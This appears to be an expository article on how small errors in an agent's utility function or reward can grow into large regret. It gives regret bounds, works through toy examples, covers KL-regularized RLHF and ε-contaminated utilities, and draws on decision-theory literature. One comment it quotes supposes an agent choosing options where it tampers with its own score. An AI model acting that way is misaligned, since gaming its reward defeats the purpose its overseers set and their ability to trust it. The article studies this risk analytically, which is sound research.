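# How small errors in an agent's utility function grow into large regret

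## Utility, regret and ways to measure an error

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these functions to describe what a decision-maker prefers. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among options to make some utility function large, such as a person, a company, a chess program or an AI system that books flights. When an agent acts on behalf of other people, the utility function it maximizes rarely matches theirs in every detail. The question is how much those people lose from the mismatch, and whether a small mismatch can cause a large loss.

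The question goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would leave the future worth nothing. In *Formalizing the fragility of values*, the research group Dovetail broadly accepts the argument but remarks that "usually small changes have small effects", and asks for the mathematics that distinguishes those usual cases from the ones where small changes have large effects.

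### Four options and a wrong choice

The true utility, U, is the function that scores outcomes as the people concerned would want them scored. The agent's utility, Û (read "U-hat"), is the function the agent actually maximizes, which many papers call the proxy. The action space is the set of options the agent can choose from, and N is the number of options in it. An option can be a single action, a plan or a whole way of behaving. Regret is the true utility of the best available option minus the true utility of the option the agent picks.

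*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to write out in full. An agent sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn, so N = 4. A turn costs time, and if both trains turn they collide.

| Switch setting | True utility U | Agent's utility Û | Regret if picked |
|---|---|---|---|
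| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both turn (collision) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The agent picks the collision because 1.0 is the highest number in its column. The best option has a true utility of 0.9 and the collision has 0.0, so the regret is 0.9, the largest possible at this junction. The agent's utility was exactly right for the other three options, but only the option it ranks highest matters for regret. If the agent had scored the collision at 0.8, it would still have been badly wrong about that option, but it would have sent both trains straight and the regret would have been zero.

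The outcome of an option is often uncertain. Options are therefore usually scored by expected utility, the average utility of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. This lets U and Û score options as well as outcomes.

### An error needs a scale

Utilities have no natural unit and no natural zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The preferences determine that function only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by any positive constant and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a transformation of this kind, since it multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32.

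What survives such a change is the ratio between differences in utility, a point that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) stresses. In the railway table, the option in which only train 2 turns lies 7/9 of the way up from the collision to the best option. That fraction has a meaning in terms of choice: the people concerned would be indifferent between that option and a gamble with a 7/9 chance of both trains going straight and a 2/9 chance of a collision. (No real railway would take the gamble. The numbers are there for illustration.)

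So "the agent's utility is off by 0.1" means nothing until someone fixes a scale. Multiplying every number in the table by 100 raises the regret to 90 but leaves no one worse off. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an agent's utility equal to the true one plus a constant can be arbitrarily far from it and still rank every option correctly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, add the opposite case: if any non-constant reward function is scaled down by a tiny factor, the result and its negative are numerically almost identical but rank everything in opposite order. Description length is no better as a measure of error. *Formalizing the fragility of values* notes that putting a minus sign in front of the true utility changes its description by about one bit, yet the agent that maximizes the result seeks out the worst outcome available.

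Researchers fix the scale in different ways. In their model of a finite world, Cross and colleagues put both functions on a calibrated scale from 0, the worst outcome imaginable, to 1, the best. In their model of a continuous world, they rescale each function so that its worst state scores 0 and its best scores 1. Skalse and colleagues leave the functions unscaled and divide the regret by the gap between the best and worst true utility the agent could achieve. For the railway, this gives 0.9/0.9 = 1, which means complete failure.

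The same mistake can look small or large depending on the scale used to measure regret. Suppose the true utilities of the available options range from 0.50 to 0.51 on the calibrated scale. An agent that picks the worst option has a regret of only 0.01 but a normalized regret of 1. Regret is the right measure of how much utility the agent lost, while normalized regret shows how large that loss was as a fraction of the most it could have lost.

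### Decisions in sequence

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, the standard description of an agent that acts many times is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

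The terms used for a single choice also apply to policies if we treat each whole policy as one option. U is then the value of a policy under the true reward, Û is its value under the agent's reward, and the action space is the set of policies. This set is vast even in toy problems. Skalse and colleagues ran one of their experiments in random worlds with 32 states and 4 actions, where there are 4^32 (about 18 billion billion) policies that fix one action for each state.

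Small errors in the reward for each step can also add up to a large error in the value of a policy. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. An error of 0.01 in the reward for each step can therefore add up to an error of 1 in the value of a policy when γ = 0.99. Anyone who quotes an error for a sequential problem has to state whether it is an error in the reward per step or in the value of a policy.

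### Base distributions and bits of optimization

Most real agents start from some habitual behavior and shift it toward higher scores, rather than searching their whole action space for the top option. The base distribution describes this starting behavior by giving the probability of each option before any optimization. For a language model, it might be the distribution of replies to a question before anyone tunes the model to score well.

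The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the agent's choices have moved from there. If p(x) is the probability of option x under the base distribution and q(x) its probability after optimization, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all options. In words, it is the average, over the options the agent now picks, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. It is zero when nothing has changed, and infinite when the agent picks something that the base distribution rules out entirely. Swapping q and p generally gives a different number. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

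Suppose all four settings at the railway junction are equally likely at the start. An agent that always picks the collision raises the collision's probability from 1/4 to 1, so the KL divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A less extreme agent might be what Cross and colleagues call a Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the base probability of each option by e^(kÛ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here k is the optimizing power, and 1/k is what physicists call the temperature. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. At k = 10 the collision gets about 70 percent of the probability and the KL divergence is about 0.95 bits. As k grows further, the divergence approaches 2 bits.

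An older measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky takes the probability that chance alone would do at least as well as the agent did, then takes the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, and the best scores 3. In general, picking the best of 2^k equally likely options scores k bits, where k now counts the doublings. If the agent is certain to pick that option, the KL divergence is also k bits.

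The match is looser for an agent that uses best-of-N, which means drawing N samples from its base distribution and keeping the one with the highest score. Wahi cites a result of Beirami and colleagues that the KL divergence is then at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats. For N = 1,024 this bound is about 8.6 bits, while counting doublings gives 10. "About k bits" is a fair rule of thumb for large N, with an error of less than 1.5 bits.

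Bits measure optimization toward the agent's utility function, so they don't show how good a choice is under the true one. The agent ranks the collision as the best of four options, so choosing it counts as log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Under the true ranking, every option is at least as good as the collision, so a random choice would always do at least as well, and the same choice counts as log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

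### Five meanings of "small error"

Assume now that U and Û share a scale from 0 to 1. People still mean at least five different things when they call the error in Û small.

The most demanding condition is that Û is nearly right for every action. The uniform error δ is the largest gap between U and Û for any action, so one very inaccurate score is enough to make it large. In the railway junction example, δ = 1.

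Nobody can check every option in a large action space, but a developer can compare Û with human judgments on a sample of cases and learn the average gap under the distribution the sample came from. At the junction, with all four settings equally likely, the average gap is 0.25. Skalse and colleagues explain that a small average gap is less reassuring than it looks, because optimizing Û changes which cases come up, and Û may be less accurate on the new ones.

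An error can also be small in the sense of being rare. The wrong fraction β is the share of outcomes, under some sampling distribution, on which U and Û disagree; at the junction it is 1/4. Because two functions hardly ever agree exactly, Cross and colleagues also use a version that counts only gaps larger than a tolerance α. When large gaps are rare, the average gap is small, and vice versa. If gaps above α occur on at most a fraction β of outcomes, the average gap is at most α + β. Conversely, if the average gap is 0.01, gaps above 0.5 can occur on at most 2 percent of outcomes. A small wrong fraction and a small average gap both still allow very large errors on a few outcomes.

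In another model of error, the agent cares mostly about the right thing and a little about something else. Its utility is a mixture, Û = (1 − ε)U + εW, where W is a wrong utility and ε is the contamination share. The post *On the fragility of values* argues that a world run by an agent of this type, one that maximizes W + U, could still be good by the standard of U. The size of ε is meaningful only if W stays on the common scale. If W can take values up to 100, the railway agent's utility is a mixture with just 1 percent contamination, in which W agrees with U on the three safe settings and gives the collision a score of 100. If W must stay between 0 and 1, only ε = 1 can produce the utilities in the table.

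In the last meaning, Û leaves out attributes that the true utility includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) let the true utility depend on L attributes of the world and the agent's utility on fewer. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective contains only the two easiest to measure. Yudkowsky's example of a missing attribute is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. A related error is to include every attribute but give them the wrong relative weights, as when people value 2a + b and the agent maximizes a + 2b.

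Which of two errors is larger can depend on which of these measures is used. Three possible errors in the railway agent's utility function illustrate this. The first is the original mistake, which scores a collision at 1.0. The second leaves collisions out, so the function counts only delays. If delays add up, the setting in which both trains turn then scores 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. The third adds 0.1 to every score.

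| Measure | Collision scored 1.0 | Collisions left out | 0.1 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform error δ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average error (all four equally likely) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Wrong fraction β | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Smallest contamination share ε | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Attributes missing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The shift in the last column has the highest wrong fraction of the three errors, yet it is harmless. The other two have the same wrong fraction as each other, but one wrecks two trains and the other, leaving out collisions, does no harm. That omission happens to be harmless at this junction because the delays alone already rank the double turn last. If turning were the faster route for both trains, the same omission would make them collide.

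Whether a small error can grow into large regret therefore depends on which measure of error is small. With ten switches instead of two, there are 1,024 settings. If one disastrous setting is scored at 1.0 and every other setting is scored correctly and below 1.0, the fraction of settings scored wrongly is about 0.1%, and the average error is at most about 0.001. The agent still picks the disastrous setting, and if that setting's true score is 0, the uniform error is still 1.

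## Errors that are small for every option

If the uniform error δ is small, regret is also small. To prove this, let a* be the option with the highest true utility and â the option the agent picks.

- U(a*) ≤ Û(a*) + δ, because no score is off by more than δ.
- Û(a*) ≤ Û(â), because the agent picks the option with the highest score.
- Û(â) ≤ U(â) + δ, again because no score is off by more than δ.

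Together these give U(a*) ≤ U(â) + 2δ, so regret is at most 2δ.

The bound does not depend on the number of options, N, so an agent that chooses among a billion options has the same guarantee as one that chooses among four. An agent that settles for an option scoring within s of the top has a regret of at most 2δ + s, so searching more thoroughly only improves the guarantee. The bound also covers options with uncertain outcomes, because if Û is within δ of U for every outcome, their expected values are within δ of each other for every gamble over outcomes.

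An example with two options shows that the factor of 2 can't be reduced. Suppose A has a true utility of 0.6 and B has a true utility of 0.4, but Û assigns 0.5 to both. Then δ = 0.1, and if the agent breaks the tie in favor of B, its regret is 0.2, or 2δ.

This worst case requires errors in opposite directions. If e(a) = Û(a) − U(a) is the error on option a, the same three steps show that regret is at most e(â) − e(a*). Any error common to all options therefore cancels, which is why adding 0.1 to every score at the railway junction did no harm.

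Actual regret can be far below the bound. When the railway agent's utility function left out collisions, δ was 0.2 and the bound was 0.4, but the regret was zero. Even when the bound is low, the agent can still pick the worst option. In the earlier example with true utilities between 0.50 and 0.51, an error of δ = 0.005 is enough to allow this.

### Only some errors matter

Only two errors entered that last formula, the one on a* and the one on â. *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a post on an online forum for AI alignment research, uses this to replace the uniform bound with a weaker condition. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Take any option b as a benchmark. The agent's loss compared with b is

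U(b) − U(â) = [U(b) − Û(b)] + [Û(b) − Û(â)] + [Û(â) − U(â)].

The first bracket is the amount by which Û underrates the benchmark. The second is zero or negative if the agent maximizes Û exactly, and the third is the amount by which Û overrates the agent's choice. If no bracket exceeds r, the loss is at most 3r, or 2r for an exact maximizer. Suppose a person's usual plan has a true utility of 0.8 and Û scores it at 0.75. An exact maximizer's choice must then score at least 0.75 under Û, and if Û overrates that choice by no more than 0.1, its true utility is at least 0.65.

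The version of the railway agent that scores the collision at 0.8 instead of 1.0 has a uniform error of 0.8, so the 2δ bound is 1.6, which is useless. The one-sided bound gives a regret of zero, because Û is right about sending both trains straight, which is both the best option and the one the agent picks.

This leads to the post's practical rule, which is to score low when in doubt. Scoring an option far too low does no harm if a good policy would never use it. Overrating what the agent does is harder to avoid, because maximizing Û steers the agent toward whatever Û overrates. Underrating is easier to control, because the benchmark can be the behavior of a person whom the designers can observe instead of the best policy.

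The post sketches a training procedure along these lines, but only as an illustration, and calls it "very flawed". People label examples of human behavior with their true reward, and the designers fit Û so that it does not underrate those examples. They train an agent on Û, collect examples of its behavior, lower Û's scores for that behavior as far as the human examples allow, and repeat. If the procedure ends with all three conditions met, the agent does no worse than the human and possibly much better. One flaw is that nobody labels the agent's behavior, so the procedure lowers the scores of good new ideas as well as bad ones.

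A small shift in where the reward lies can also create a large uniform error. In the post's example, the options are points on a line, and the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the agent's reward is instead 1 at the point 0.999 and 0 everywhere else. The agent goes to 0.999 and gets a true reward of 0. The uniform error is 1, the full range of the true reward. Now suppose the agent's reward is 0.999 at the point 1, 0.001 at the point 0.999, and −10 at the point 2. The uniform error is 10 because of the point 2, but the agent still goes to the point 1 and gets the full true reward.

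The post concludes that assigning high value to the wrong things is bad, while misjudging the value of the right things is "not too bad". The loss from a misplaced target depends on how steeply the true utility falls away from its peak. If the slope never exceeds L, an agent that stops a distance h from the peak loses at most L·h. This bound doesn't apply when the peak is a spike, because a spike's slope has no such limit.

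### Errors that add up over time

When an agent acts many times, errors in the reward for each step add up. If its reward is within δ of the true reward for every action in every state, the value of any policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Applying the 2δ bound to whole policies limits regret to 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 20δ for γ = 0.9 and 200δ for γ = 0.99.

Whether 200δ is a lot depends on how often true rewards arrive. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), and the regret is at most a fraction 2δ of that, whatever the discount factor. When true rewards are rare, the regret can be a much larger fraction of the highest possible value. Suppose an agent's only true reward is 1, earned once by finishing a job. Its own reward function is correct except that it gives 0.02 for every step of loitering. With γ = 0.9, loitering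 forever is worth 0.2 to the agent, so it finishes the job at once. With γ = 0.99, loitering forever is worth 2, twice as much as finishing, so the agent never finishes.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, study a different error, in which the agent knows the rewards but has only estimates of each state's optimal value, the discounted reward an optimal policy would collect from there. The agent acts greedily, which means that at each step it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. If every estimate is within v of the correct value, the agent's loss from any starting state is at most 2γv/(1 − γ). This is 18v for γ = 0.9 and 198v for γ = 0.99. The bound tightens an earlier one by Bertsekas by a factor of γ.

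To prove it, take the state in which the agent loses the most, and call that loss ℓ. The action the agent takes there looks to it at least as good as the optimal one. Its estimates of the next states' values are off by at most v in either direction, and it discounts them by γ, so the action is worse by at most 2γv if the agent acts optimally afterward. But the agent keeps acting greedily, which loses it at most another γℓ from the next state on. So ℓ ≤ 2γv + γℓ, which rearranges to the bound.

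The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises differently here than in the reward bound. An agent that compares whole policies once, using values that are off by at most v, loses at most 2v. The greedy agent uses its faulty estimates at every step and can lose up to 2γv each time. When the immediate rewards are also off by up to δ, Singh and Yee's bound becomes (2γv + 2δ)/(1 − γ). With perfect value estimates, this reduces to the reward bound, 2δ/(1 − γ).

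Singh and Yee warn that a small discounted loss doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeded. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, the goal has a value of about 0.005 at the start. An agent that never reaches it has a regret of only about 0.005, although it has failed completely.

They also acknowledge that nobody can compute v without knowing the optimal values. Instead, they update the estimates by one step of calculation and measure how much each estimate changes. The largest change, divided by 1 − γ, is an upper limit on v. This works because the calculation uses the true rewards, which an agent with the wrong utility function doesn't have.

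### When the loss shrinks with the square of the error

Making the error ten times smaller makes the 2δ bound on the loss ten times smaller. If the options form a continuum and the true utility has a rounded peak, the loss itself can shrink a hundredfold.

Let each option x be a number or a list of numbers, and write ∇U for the gradient, the list of slopes of U in each direction. U is strongly concave with curvature m if it bends downward at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is −m:

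U(y) ≤ U(x) + ∇U(x)·(y − x) − (m/2)|y − x|².

Suppose Û has its maximum at a point x̂ inside the range of options, so its slope there is zero. If the gradients of U and Û differ by at most g, then U has a slope of at most g at x̂. Setting x = x̂ and y to the best option under U in the inequality shows that regret is at most g·d − (m/2)d², where d is the distance between the two options. This bound is largest at d = g/m, so regret is at most g²/(2m).

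Suppose an agent divides a budget between two projects and gives a share x to project A. The true utility is U = 1 − 2(x − 0.5)², so an even split is best and m = 4. The agent has a slight bias toward project A, Û = U + 0.1x, so g = 0.1. It picks x = 0.525 and loses 0.00125 in true utility, which is exactly g²/(2m). The uniform error δ is 0.1, so the 2δ bound allows a loss of up to 0.2. If the bias doubles, the loss quadruples to 0.005.

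This result depends on the curvature of U. If U is a straight line, m is zero and the bound is infinite, since even a small slope error can move the agent's choice from one end of the range to the other. A small gap between scores also doesn't guarantee a small gap between slopes, because ripples in Û only 0.001 high can be arbitrarily steep if they are narrow enough.

When U has no curvature, a penalty on changing behavior can add it. Suppose the agent chooses a distribution q over options to maximize expected Û minus τ·KL(q‖p), where p is the base distribution and τ weights the penalty. The solution, q_Û, is the Boltzmann distribution with k = 1/τ, which is proportional to p(x)·e^(Û(x)/τ). Let q_U be the corresponding solution for the true utility U.

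Under the true utility, any distribution q scores exactly τ·KL(q‖q_U) less than q_U does on the penalized objective, which follows from substituting the formula for q_U into that objective. The regret of q_Û on this objective is therefore τ·KL(q_Û‖q_U).

To bound this divergence, move gradually from U to Û through the mixtures U + s(Û − U), with s running from 0 to 1. Let V(s) be the variance of the error Û − U under the Boltzmann distribution for mixture s. Differentiating the logarithm of the normalizing constant twice, then integrating by parts, gives

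KL(q_Û‖q_U) = (1/τ²) ∫₀¹ s·V(s) ds.

A quantity between −δ and δ has variance at most δ², and the integral of s from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The regret on the penalized objective is therefore at most τ·δ²/(2τ²) = δ²/(2τ). With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, this bound is 0.0025. The 2δ bound, which also holds here because the penalty is the same under both utilities, is 0.1. The 2δ bound is tighter when τ is below δ/4.

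Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove nearly the same result in a model of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of tuning language models on people's ratings. They bound the penalized regret by 1/τ times the expected squared error of the reward, which is at most δ²/τ. This is twice the bound above, because they round a weight between 0 and 1 up to 1, whereas integrating over s turns it into 1/2. But their version only requires the mean squared error to be small under one of the intermediate distributions, so the bound can stay small even if a few unlikely options have large errors.

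Under the squared bound, training also requires less data. If n ratings leave an error of about 1/√n, a linear bound gives a regret of about 1/√n and a squared bound gives about 1/n. To cut regret to a tenth of its value, a developer would need about a hundred times as many ratings according to the older analyses. According to Zhao and colleagues, the developer would need only about ten times as many, once the target regret is small enough.

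Regret on the penalized objective is measured against another agent under the same penalty, so it leaves out the loss that the penalty can cause by keeping both agents away from the best option. Ordinary regret includes that loss and is at most τ·ln(1/p(a*)) + δ²/(2τ), where p(a*) is the base probability of the best option. If that probability is 1/1,024, even the best choice of τ gives a guarantee of about 3.7δ, which is worse than the 2δ for an agent with no penalty. A KL penalty is therefore poor protection against errors that are small for every option. The reason to use one is that a few options might have large errors.

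### Flat maxima and crude weights

Psychologists who studied decisions called this pattern the flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) argue in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* that when a choice depends on a point on a continuum, fairly large shifts of that point usually make very little difference to the expected payoff. They write that researchers had already rediscovered this fact, "with dismay", perhaps a dozen times.

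In one of their examples, a person judges which of two objects is brighter and earns one cent for each correct answer. The person names the first object whenever the probability that it is brighter exceeds some cutoff. The best cutoff is 1/2, which earns an average of 0.75 cents per trial if all probabilities are equally common. A cutoff of 1/4 or 3/4 earns 0.6875 cents, only about 8 percent less. Even drawing a new cutoff at random on every trial lowers earnings by only about 11 percent. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best cutoff, so a cutoff of 3/8, which is half as far from 1/2 as 1/4 is, loses only about 2 percent.

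Von Winterfeldt and Edwards found this worrying for experimenters, who use payments to make subjects answer carefully, but "immensely reassuring" for anyone concerned about the fate of humanity, since serious stupidity often does little harm. They noted that a small percentage loss can still be a large amount, since one percent of a billion dollars is ten million. They also set aside what they call a diabolical subject, who finds the ideal cutoff and then gives the opposite answer every time. The worst result of a trial in their experiments was a lost payment of a few cents, so they did not test decisions where an error could cause a disaster such as a train collision.

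*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) provides evidence about a different kind of error, in which someone includes the right attributes but weights them crudely. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, tested how well weighted sums of test scores, grades and similar measures predict an outcome. They gave each weight the correct sign and drew its size at random, 10,000 times for each data set. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

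| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

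Random weights did at least as well as the average human judge in every row, and equal weights did better still. In three of the four data sets where the comparison was possible, equal weights beat weights fitted by regression to part of the data. Dawes concludes that one must "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

This is encouraging for an agent that has the right list of values but only rough weights, though it holds only under strict conditions. The signs must be right, the measures must be on comparable scales, and, as Dawes notes, the measures should not be negatively correlated. Suppose two measures, a and b, vary equally. If they are uncorrelated, 2a + b and a + 2b have a correlation of 0.80. If a and b have a correlation of −0.8, the two sums are uncorrelated, and if the correlation between a and b is even more negative, the sums tend to rank options in opposite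 order.

An agent faces negative correlation when it has to trade one good thing against another. Suppose a and b can each be 0 or 1 independently. An agent that maximizes a + 2b chooses a = b = 1, which is also the best choice for people who value 2a + b. But if a and b must add up to 1, the agent chooses a = 0 and b = 1, the worst option for those people.

Dawes also describes a real choice of police ammunition in Denver, where officials disagreed about how to weigh stopping power against injury and danger to bystanders. Researchers gave the criteria equal weights and found a bullet that was better than the standard one on all counts. All but eight of the candidates were clearly inferior to some other candidate, so any sensible weights would have chosen one of those eight. Crude weights can rule out the clearly inferior options, but the regret from using them to choose among the rest depends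 on how much those options differ.

Correlation also doesn't measure regret. Critics told Dawes that his comparisons needed an explicit penalty for mistakes. He replied that most social decisions involve choosing the better candidates from a pool, so a good ranking is what matters. That answer works for a university filling many places from one pool of applicants, but much less well for an agent that searches millions of options for the single highest score, because a correlation measured on ordinary cases is weak evidence about the most extreme one.

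### Why a uniform bound is rarely available

To use the 2δ bound, someone has to know that no available option has a large error, and testing a sample cannot establish that. A railway junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. If an inspector checks 10,000 of them at random and finds no errors, he can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 300 settings have the wrong score, but the test doesn't limit how wrong those scores could be. Cross and colleagues point out that each added switch makes the problem worse, because the number of settings grows exponentially.

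If U and Û are smooth, so that neither can change by more than L per unit of distance, and every option lies within a distance h of a tested one, then the uniform error is at most the largest error found in the tests plus 2L·h. But the number of tests needed soon becomes impossible. With ten test values for each attribute, three attributes require a thousand tests and ten attributes require ten billion. When nothing limits the slope, the error between test points can be large, as in the reward spike.

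The world model can also be wrong. A commenter on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* notes that its proof assumes that the model of the environment is correct and that no one is trying to exploit the agent's utility function. The commenter therefore thinks the result covers only "regressional Goodhart", the mild case in which a score equals the true goal plus some noise.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objects in another comment that uniform bounds are unrealistic in many cases. Demski expects Û to be very wrong about a few options, such as ones where the agent tampers with its own score. Demski suggests that it is more realistic to assume a low average error over some distribution, such as the plans people might think up. That assumption gives no comparable guarantee for a maximizer, which may well choose one of the few options where the error is enormous.

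## A small share of a wrong utility mixed into the right one

Another way to limit regret is to allow large errors but restrict their source. In the mixture model, Û = (1 − ε)U + εW, every error comes from the share ε of the wrong utility W. Using this model requires knowing how much W the agent can get and how much U it would give up in return, but it doesn't require testing every option.

### A formula from statistics

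The formula comes from the statistician Peter Huber's 1964 work on estimating a quantity when a few measurements contain gross errors. In his model, each measurement comes from the usual bell curve with probability 1 − ε and from some unknown distribution with probability ε. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately right.

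Even a tiny ε can greatly increase the variance. Suppose 99 percent of measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have a standard deviation of 10. The variance is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, about double what it would be without the bad measurements. If the bad ones have a standard deviation of 100, the variance is about a hundred times as high. Huber proposed an estimator that treats measurements near the center as an ordinary average does but limits the influence of distant ones.

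That remedy has no direct counterpart for an agent's utility. Outliers stand out when someone measures one quantity many times, but Û gives only a single number for each option, with U and W already added together.

Bayesian statisticians applied the formula to prior beliefs, the probabilities given to each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) write the prior as (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the prior an expert has stated, q is a contamination, and ε is the amount of error that seems possible. They study how much the conclusions can change as q varies.

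The conclusions can change a lot. Suppose an expert thinks a machine has a fault with probability 0.001, and a test comes out positive 1,000 times as often for faulty machines as for sound ones. After a positive test, the probability of a fault is about 0.50. Replacing 1 percent of the prior with a distribution that gives the fault probability 1 raises the prior probability to about 0.011 and the probability after the test to about 0.92. The effect is large because 1 percent is ten times the probability that the expert gave to the fault. Berger and Berliner also consider narrower classes of contamination, such as symmetric distributions with a single peak.

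Ruggeri, Martín and Ríos Insua (2003), in *Optimal alternative robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, build on earlier work with ε-contamination and let both the prior and the utility be wrong. They measure the error in the utility by its largest size, the uniform error δ. Ruggeri (2003), in *Joint Sensitivity in Bayesian Decision Theory*, warns that errors in both at once can greatly influence decisions.

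Contamination in an agent's beliefs adds to contamination in its utility. If an agent has the right utility but gives a share η of its belief to a wrong distribution q, its score for an option a is (1 − η) times the correct expected utility plus η times the expected utility under q. This has the same form as the score from a contaminated utility, with W(a) equal to the expected utility of a under q. If an agent's beliefs and utility are each 1 percent contaminated, only 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01 percent of the weight in its score is on the correct expected utility.

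### What a share can cost

Let a* again be the best option under U and â the option the agent picks. Since the agent maximizes Û,

(1 − ε)U(â) + εW(â) ≥ (1 − ε)U(a*) + εW(a*).

Moving the terms in U to one side and dividing by 1 − ε gives

U(a*) − U(â) ≤ (ε/(1 − ε)) · [W(â) − W(a*)].

So regret is at most ε/(1 − ε) times the gain in W. With ε = 1 percent, the factor is 1/99, so the agent gives up one unit of U only if it gains at least 99 units of W.

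If U and W both lie between 0 and 1, a 1 percent share of W limits regret to about 0.0101. The 2δ bound gives 0.02, because Û − U = ε(W − U) and δ is therefore at most ε. Knowing that the error is a mixture roughly halves the upper bound on regret.

If W can take large values, giving it a small share does not guarantee small regret. In the railway example with 1 percent contamination, choosing the collision over the best setting gains 100 − 0.9 = 99.1 in W, so the bound on regret is about 1.001. The actual regret is 0.9.

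The range of W matters only over the options the agent can reach. Suppose U runs from 0 to 1, ε is 1 percent, and W counts postage stamps. An agent that can acquire at most 20 stamps has a regret of at most 20/99, or about 0.2. If the same agent, with the same utility function, gets control of a printing press and can make a million stamps, the bound rises above 10,000, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

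The agent's choices depend only on U plus ε/(1 − ε) times W, so a smaller W with a larger share can produce the same behavior. For example, giving W a 1 percent share leads to the same choices as giving W/100 a share of about 50 percent.

### Splitting a budget

Suppose ε is 1 percent and an agent has one unit of some resource, such as land or electricity. It gives a fraction x to what people want and the remaining 1 − x to what W rewards. Each unit of the resource yields one unit of what people want or y units of what W rewards.

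If both utilities are linear, U = x and W = y(1 − x), and the agent maximizes 0.99x + 0.01y(1 − x). It allocates nothing to W while the yield y is below 99 and everything once y exceeds 99. Raising the yield from 98 to 100 therefore increases regret from zero to 1, the largest possible value.

With logarithmic utilities, each doubling of the resource adds the same utility. Let U = ln x and W = ln(y(1 − x)) = ln y + ln(1 − x). The yield y only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent maximizes 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.99. It therefore puts 1 percent of the resource toward W however high the yield is, and regret is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01.

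Square roots lie between these cases. With U = √x and W = √(y(1 − x)), the ratio of W's portion to the people's portion is y/9,801.

| Yield y | W's portion, linear | W's portion, square root | W's portion, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 98 | 0% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.01% | 1% |
| 9,801 | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99% | 1% |

The general bound is infinite in the logarithmic case, even though the regret is tiny. The people's best option allocates nothing to W, so it scores minus infinity under W, which makes the gain in W infinite. How close regret comes to the bound depends on the shapes of U and W.

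The outcome also depends on which of the two utilities has diminishing returns. Suppose the agent has B units to divide, U = ln x, where x is the number of units people get, and W is the number of units that go to W. The agent gives people the first 99 units and puts the rest toward W, so people get only 99 units even if B is a million. If U is linear and W logarithmic instead, 1/99 of a unit goes to W and people get everything else.

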